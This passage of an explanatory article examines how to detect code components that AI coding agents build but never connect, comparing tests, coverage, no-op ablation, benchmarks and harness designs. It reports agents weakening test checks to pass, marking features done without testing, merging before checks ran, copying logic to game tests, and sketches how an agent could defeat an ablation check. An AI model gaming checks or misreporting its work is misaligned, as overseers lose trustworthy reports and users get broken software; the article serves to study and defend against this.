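In 18 of the 25 modules, the result never reached any output. Four others only added decoration, such as a text label or a data field that nothing acted on. Two did real work but then discarded the result, or reported success even when nothing was attached to carry out an action. The last computed seven results, ignored them all and sent a request to a language model.

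Most of the 18 modules contained little more than fixed numbers, keyword counts or random choices, and connecting them would not have given users what the modules' names suggested. The auditors described only two as real algorithms that were simply not connected. One of these divided up processing resources, and no production code called it.

The audit also names three forms of idle code, which this table compares with the shop.

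| Idle form | What it would look like in the shop | Case in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Connected but never called | `checkout()` stores `apply_discount` in a variable and never calls it | A filter holds links to four modules and calls none of them |
| Called but inert | `checkout()` calls a discount function with an empty body | A "broadcast" method does nothing |
| Called but content-blind | The discount function returns the same amount for every cart | A score stayed at 0.3867 for 200 different inputs |

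Content-blind code is the hardest to find by slicing, since the value does reach the output. Finding it requires checking which of its inputs the function reads. Chen and colleagues write that neither reachability analysis nor tools that record what runs can detect any of the three forms. That claim seems too strong for code that is connected but never called. A name search would count the stored link as a use, but a precise call graph would not, and a recording of the running program would show no calls. When the researchers ran the filter, they counted zero calls to its four modules.

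The paper does not show that an agent wrote the repository, so the audit isn't evidence about coding agents' mistakes. The auditors were four language-model agents with read-only access, which answered the questions and cited line numbers. Nobody measured whether a second set of auditors would have reached the same answers. The researchers ran experiments on 11 of the modules, and none contradicted the agents' verdict on whether a module was dead. For the other 14, the only evidence is the agents' reading of the source.

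Two repairs suggest that the audit could distinguish broken code from names with no real implementation behind them. The repository's planner was supposed to find a sequence of steps to a goal, but it solved only 1 of 36 tasks. Among other faults, it compared a plan's accumulated cost with a limit on the number of steps, so it gave up too early. The researchers had predicted that one round of repairs would be enough, but fixing four faults raised the total only to 23. They then found a fifth fault, in how the planner recognised duplicates, and after they fixed it the planner solved all 36 tasks.

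This shows that the planner already had a working search that its faults had masked, but not that the whole system improved, since the researchers wrote the 36 tasks for the planner alone. The other repair is closer to connecting a component. A controller computed an adjustment to its output and then discarded it. When the researchers applied the adjustment, the error fell by 52%, although they reported only one run, on a task chosen to suit the mechanism.

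Chen and colleagues found the clearest case of a working component left unused when they applied their method to one part of a second system. That part scores how strongly the pieces of a network depend on each other. It includes a check that compares the score with the result for shuffled data, so that random noise doesn't count as a real connection. The check correctly rejected noise when run separately. But the live program looked up the data for the check in a table that listed only two of the four possible sources. When the data came from either of the other two, the program skipped the check without an error and accepted noise as a connected network. Most of the repair is adding the missing entry to the table.

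## Which tests catch an unconnected component?

Source analysis can show whether a code path leads to a component, but a team usually also wants to see the program do what the user asked for. Tests differ widely in how well they reveal a missing connection, and a check that catches one kind can miss another. In the shop, a customer with an order of 120 should pay 108 because `apply_discount()` reduced the total.

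### Six checks on the same discount

This table shows which checks give a visible sign of the fault in each form of the gap.

| Check | (a) Nothing calls it | (b) Its caller is unused | (c) Result thrown away | (d) A copy does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of `apply_discount()` | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| `checkout()` with a mock discount, checking only that it was called | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
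| `checkout()` with real parts, checking the charge | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| End-to-end test, checking the charge | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Coverage recorded during the end-to-end test | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
| No-op ablation, comparing the charge before and after | Found | Found | Found | Found |

The unit tests call the function directly, so nothing in `checkout()` can affect them.

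The second row uses a mock, a stand-in for a real part of the program that returns a prepared answer and records how other code called it. In Python, such a test could look like this:

```python
def test_checkout_uses_discount():
    with patch("checkout.apply_discount", return_value=77) as discount, \
         patch("checkout.charge_card") as card:
        checkout.checkout(cart_of_120)
    discount.assert_called_once_with(120)   # did checkout call it?
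    card.assert_called_once_with(77)        # did checkout use the result?
```

If the test has only the first of its two final checks, it passes in form (c), where `checkout()` calls the function but ignores its return value. It fails in form (d), because `checkout.py` never imports the function and Python raises an error when the test tries to replace it. Adding the second check makes the test fail in form (c) too. No correct calculation gives 77, so the shop can charge that amount only by using the mock's return value.

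This test is fast and finds all four forms, but whoever writes it must already know that `checkout()` should call the function. An agent that wrote `price_order()` in form (b) might use the same mock to test that function instead of `checkout()`, and the test would pass. A test can also supply a connection that the real program lacks. At UpSquad, the startup code had to create the approval component, and a test that creates the component itself can't show whether the startup code does.

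Where a test starts matters even when it uses real parts. A test that starts at `price_order()` passes in form (b) because that function does use the discount. Even an end-to-end test can bypass the path it should check. For example, the tests of Meiklejohn's social app created posts without using the app's form.

An end-to-end test must also check the right result, because a test that only waits for a "thank you" page passes in all four forms. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026) recommends looking at which control the agent used, what happened after the click, and whether the result "survived a fresh read". In the shop, that could mean reloading the receipt to check that the lower price was saved and not just displayed.

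Coverage tools record which lines of code run. During an end-to-end order of 120, the body of `apply_discount()` never runs in forms (a), (b) and (d), so coverage can reveal the copy that the end-to-end test misses. But the team has to check the new function's own coverage, because one unused function barely changes the total percentage. It also has to leave out the unit tests, which would mark the function as covered. Some tools omit files that the program never loads, so a file's absence from the report can also be a warning. But a function may also not run because it belongs to a feature that no test tried.

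One end-to-end run with coverage therefore finds all four forms. It can still miss a combination of (c) and (d):

```python
def checkout(cart):
    total = sum(item.price for item in cart)
    apply_discount(total)        # runs, but the result is thrown away
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9      # the copy does the work
    charge_card(total)
```

Here the customer pays 108 and coverage shows that the function ran. Replacing the function's body with a no-op would reveal the problem, because the customer would still pay 108.

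### How to run a no-op ablation

A team can use this procedure on any component whose effect a test can observe:

1. **Write down what the user should get.** Pressing "Pay" on an order of 120 should charge the card 108.
2. **Test that result on the unchanged program several times.** If the test fails, the team has already found a fault, and if the result varies, the test needs fixing first.
3. **Replace the component's body with neutral code.** For the discount, this is `return total`.
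4. **Rebuild and restart the program, then run the component's own unit tests.** The tests for 120 and 200 should now fail. If they pass, the replacement probably has not taken effect.
5. **Repeat the test from step 2.** If the shop now charges 120, it depends on the function. If it still charges 108, the discount comes from somewhere else.
6. **If nothing changed, disable a part that is certainly connected, such as `charge_card()`.** The test should fail. If it doesn't, it can't show whether the discount is connected either.
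7. **Restore the original code and run all the tests again.**

In forms (a) to (c), the procedure ends at step 2 because the shop charges 120 before anyone replaces anything. Ablation is mainly useful for form (d) and the combination above, where the ordinary test passes.

An unchanged result is meaningful only if the test depends on the discount. A test that checks for the "thank you" page passes before and after the replacement, even in a shop where the discount works. A test with an order of 40 is also uninformative, because that order gets no discount. Ma and colleagues used controls like the one in step 6 to rule out this problem in the table experiment.

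The replacement also matters, because code that raises an error would show only whether the function runs. In form (c), the shop would crash, so the function would appear connected even though no customer benefits from it.

A component may be connected and needed even if disabling it doesn't change a test's result. Suppose both the browser and the server check that a coupon is valid. Disabling the server's check won't affect a test that uses the browser, but the shop still needs that check to stop people who send requests directly to the server. It is also a mistake to conclude that a discount works for customers who press "Pay" because it passed a test of telephone orders, which take a different route through the system.

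Ablation is closely related to mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in a program and reruns the tests. If no test fails, the tests have a gap. In the shop, the tool might change 0.9 to 0.8 in `apply_discount()`. In a usual run, the unit tests would catch the changed rate, so the result would be reassuring even though no customer gets the discount. To find out whether the shop uses the function, the team has to leave out the unit tests and run only tests that go through the shop.

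Mutation testing can also show whether the tests would detect a lost connection. Once the discount works, a tool can delete the call from `checkout()`, recreating form (a). If every test still passes, a later change could disconnect the discount without anyone noticing.

### How well do agents write mocks?

A mock can check that one part of a system calls another, but an inaccurate mock can hide a missing call. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses deleted calls and similar faults to study the mocks that language models write. It cites an analysis of more than 1.2 million commits, which found that agents add mocks more often than human developers do.

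MockBench is a set of 165 tasks from real projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. Each task began with a working test file stripped of its mocks, their prepared answers, and the checks on how the program called the mocks. Six language models filled in the missing parts without running anything. Three agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) could also run the tests and correct their work for up to 300 seconds. All three used DeepSeek-v4-pro, which was also one of the six models tested alone.

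Being able to run the tests helped the agents pass many more of them. In Java, DeepSeek alone passed 44% of the test cases, while the agents passed between 71% and 89%. But the agents were worse at reproducing the reference checks on calls. In Python, they reproduced only 37% to 47% of these checks, while DeepSeek alone reproduced 72%.

The researchers then planted faults in the code under test by deleting, repeating or reordering calls, changing what a call passed on, or adding calls that should not happen. They kept only faults that the reference checks on calls could detect and the tests' other checks could not. This table shows how many of these faults the generated tests caught, counting only test files that passed on the correct code.

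| Language | DeepSeek alone | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 69% | 71% | 64% | 60% |
| Python | 98% | 90% | 70% | 82% |

Running the tests can lead an agent to weaken a check. In one case, the reference test for Zipkin, a program that traces requests, required exactly two calls to a function. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, which failed. It then changed the check to "at least once", so the test passed but could no longer detect extra calls. Ning and colleagues examined flawed test files written by agents by hand and found that 67% of the Java files and 82% of the Python files had a missing or weakened check on calls.

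The same kind of repair could hide a missing connection in the shop. In form (c), the mock test fails because the shop charges 120 instead of 77. An agent could make the test pass by changing it to check only that the shop charged the card, but the customer would still pay full price.

When the agents had 600 seconds instead of 300, they got more tests to pass, but their mocks were no closer to the reference. But the researchers had removed the code for the real parts that the mocks replaced, so the agents had less information than they would in most projects. All three agents also used the same model, and agents using other models may be more careful.

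### Testing the page, the server and the database

An unfinished website can also look complete. For example, a form can accept a customer's details and display a success message without storing anything. In *FullStack-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to detect this and gave their agents tools to test each layer during development.

The benchmark has 101 requests for websites and three kinds of test:

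- **Front end (647 tests).** A model operates the page in a browser. The test counts as passed only if the database log also shows the activity that the action required.
- **Back end (604 tests).** Another model sends requests directly to the server and judges the replies. The researchers report the results both with and without a check of the database log.
- **Database (389 tests).** A model looks at the column names and the first five rows of each table and judges whether they meet the request.

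This table gives results for six systems that all used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The researchers explicitly asked the other systems to build a back end too. In the first two result columns, the second number includes the database check.

| System | Front end | Back end | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Agent | 61.4% → 56.0% | 67.2% → 39.6% | 62.0% |
| OpenHands | 45.1% → 40.4% | 64.9% → 35.8% | 72.5% |
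| Qwen-Code | 39.9% → 36.2% | 59.3% → 25.8% | 68.4% |
| TDDev | 23.3% → 21.8% | 41.2% → 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Bolt.diy | 22.8% → 20.3% | 35.9% → 12.7% | 13.6% |
| FullStack-Dev (the researchers' system) | 67.8% → 64.7% | 83.4% → 77.8% | 77.9% |

OpenHands's results show why the extra check is useful. Its servers gave acceptable replies in 65% of the tests, but in only 36% did the log also show the right database activity. Its databases met 73% of the requirements, so many of its sites probably had a suitable database that the server did not use where it should have, which would be an unconnected component. Lu and colleagues report that such systems often served made-up data instead. The comparison is only suggestive, because they did not count unconnected databases and they tested the databases separately from the servers.

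The front-end scores fell much less, perhaps because many actions on a page don't need a database. Volunteers checked the automatic judges by reviewing 200 results of each kind, and agreed with 90.5% of the front-end verdicts, 94% of the back-end ones and 97.5% of the database ones.

FullStack-Dev's agents had two testing tools while they worked. One started the site, had a model try it in a browser and reported which action caused an error. The other started the server, sent it a request and returned the reply and any error messages. Without the browser tool, the front-end score fell from 64.7% to 51.9%. Without the request tool, the back-end score fell from 77.8% to 57.9%, and the agent needed 116 steps on average instead of 75.

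FullStack-Dev also divides the work, but the back-end agent gives the front-end agent a summary of the routes it has built. When a single agent did everything, it scored 61.4% on the back end and 63.5% on the database. Agents that split a job can miss a connection, as they did in SAM, but these results suggest that a clear handover can make a split job work better than an undivided one.

### Letting the harness decide when work is done

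An agent with good testing tools may not use them, or may ignore the results. To avoid relying on the agent, the harness can run the checks itself when the agent says it has finished.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents that build a web application over many sessions. Late in a project, an agent sometimes saw that earlier sessions had made progress and declared the whole job done. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises the post, Claude also tended to mark features complete without testing them end to end, even when it had run unit tests or sent requests directly to the server.

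Anthropic's solution starts with a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the first session wrote more than 200, each marked as failing. In Anthropic's format, the shop's discount would look like this:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "Orders above 100 get 10% off",
  "steps": [
    "Put goods worth 120 in the cart",
    "Press 'Pay'",
    "Verify that the card is charged 108"
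  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Later sessions worked on one feature at a time. According to mejba.me, the agent had to try each feature in a browser before changing `passes` to true. The steps start where a customer would, so an agent that follows them will see that the "Pay" button still charges 120. But the agent sets `passes` itself, so the list is only as reliable as the agent's account of what it tested.

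*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a later system at Anthropic in which a second agent makes this decision. Before each stage of work, the coding agent and the evaluator agree on the criteria for "done". One stage of a video game editor had 27. The evaluator then uses the running program in a browser, checks the server and database, and sends the work back if any score is too low.

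Rajasekaran compared this system with a single agent given the same one-sentence request. The single agent's editor looked right, but characters in the game did not respond to the controls because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. In the full system's version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play. It cost more than 20 times as much, and it had a planning agent that expanded the request into 16 features. One comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

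The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment. At first it found real faults, then judged them minor and approved the work. After the adjustments, it caught some features that looked finished but didn't work. In a music program built with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that the record button switched on and off but never captured any sound. It still missed faults in features it had not tested thoroughly.

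A harness can leave less to judgement when the expected result is as clear as a price. For the discount, it could respond to the agent's completion report like this:

```text
1. Start a clean copy of the shop.
2. Order goods worth 120.       Charge is not 108 -> return the actual charge
3. Check coverage of new code.  A function never ran -> ask what should use it
4. Ablate apply_discount().     Charge is still 108 -> report that it has no effect
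5. Accept the work and attach the results to the agent's report.
```

The agent should be able to respond to a failure at step 3, since the function may be meant for a later task or for a case this order doesn't cover. The other failures show the agent what is wrong from the customer's side.

The harness must also require that the checks have run and passed, not merely that none has failed. Meiklejohn found that Claude had merged changes before the project's automatic checks had started. The project's rules blocked changes with failing checks, but these changes had no check results yet.

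Some teams rely on written rules instead. Chrome for Developers' *How P2ER built a high-trust environment for agentic coding* describes a project whose instructions require agents to inspect the running application before telling the user that a component appears on the page. However, agents can overlook written rules, as many did in Matter's experiment.

### Slow, unstable and easy to aim for

End-to-end tests take time because the program has to start, the user may have to log in and pages have to load. Phoenix's *Put Browser Verification at the End of the Agent Loop* recommends using faster checks while the code is changing and the browser only once the work is stable. The same run can measure coverage, and ablation needs only the tests for the affected feature. If such a test takes a minute, checking five new components this way adds about five minutes plus the time to rebuild.

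Rajasekaran's music program took nearly four hours to build and cost $124 in model use, so it makes sense to reserve a separate evaluator for difficult work. Rajasekaran found the evaluator worthwhile for tasks the model couldn't do reliably alone, and unnecessary for easier ones. A fixed test of the "Pay" button costs far less and is worth running every time.

Unstable tests are harder to deal with. If each of 50 tests fails by chance 2% of the time, at least one will fail in 64% of runs, and the harness will keep sending back good work. In BOBA-Bench, such false alarms sometimes led agents to break working code.

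In an ablation, a chance failure can make an unconnected component look connected. If a test fails by chance 5% of the time, a single run after the replacement will mislead the team one time in 20. Requiring three failures in a row reduces this to one in 8,000, if the failures are independent. The team should also check why the test failed, because a charge of 120 shows that the shop depends on the function, but a slow page load doesn't.

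The last objection is that an agent can treat the test as the goal, as the copies in the table experiment showed. Developers who use such tests as training rewards face the same problem.

An agent can also change the test. A course page from Anthropic suggests writing the test for a bug fix first, confirming that it fails for the expected reason, and then using a hook (a command that the harness runs automatically) to stop the agent from editing it. The same order works for a new feature. The shop's test should fail with a charge of 120 before the agent starts, and the agent should not be able to edit the test after that.

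Protecting the test does not stop an agent from copying the discount logic, so the harness still needs coverage or ablation. An agent that knew about the ablation could defeat a careless one by keeping its own copy of the discount and making `checkout()` crash whenever `apply_discount(200)` did not return 180. The test would then fail when the harness replaced `apply_discount()`, and the shop would wrongly appear to depend on it for the discount.

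A stricter version changes the component in a way that has a predictable result. If the harness sets the rate in `apply_discount()` to 15%, an order of 120 should cost 102. A copy would still charge 108, and the trick with the crash would charge nothing.
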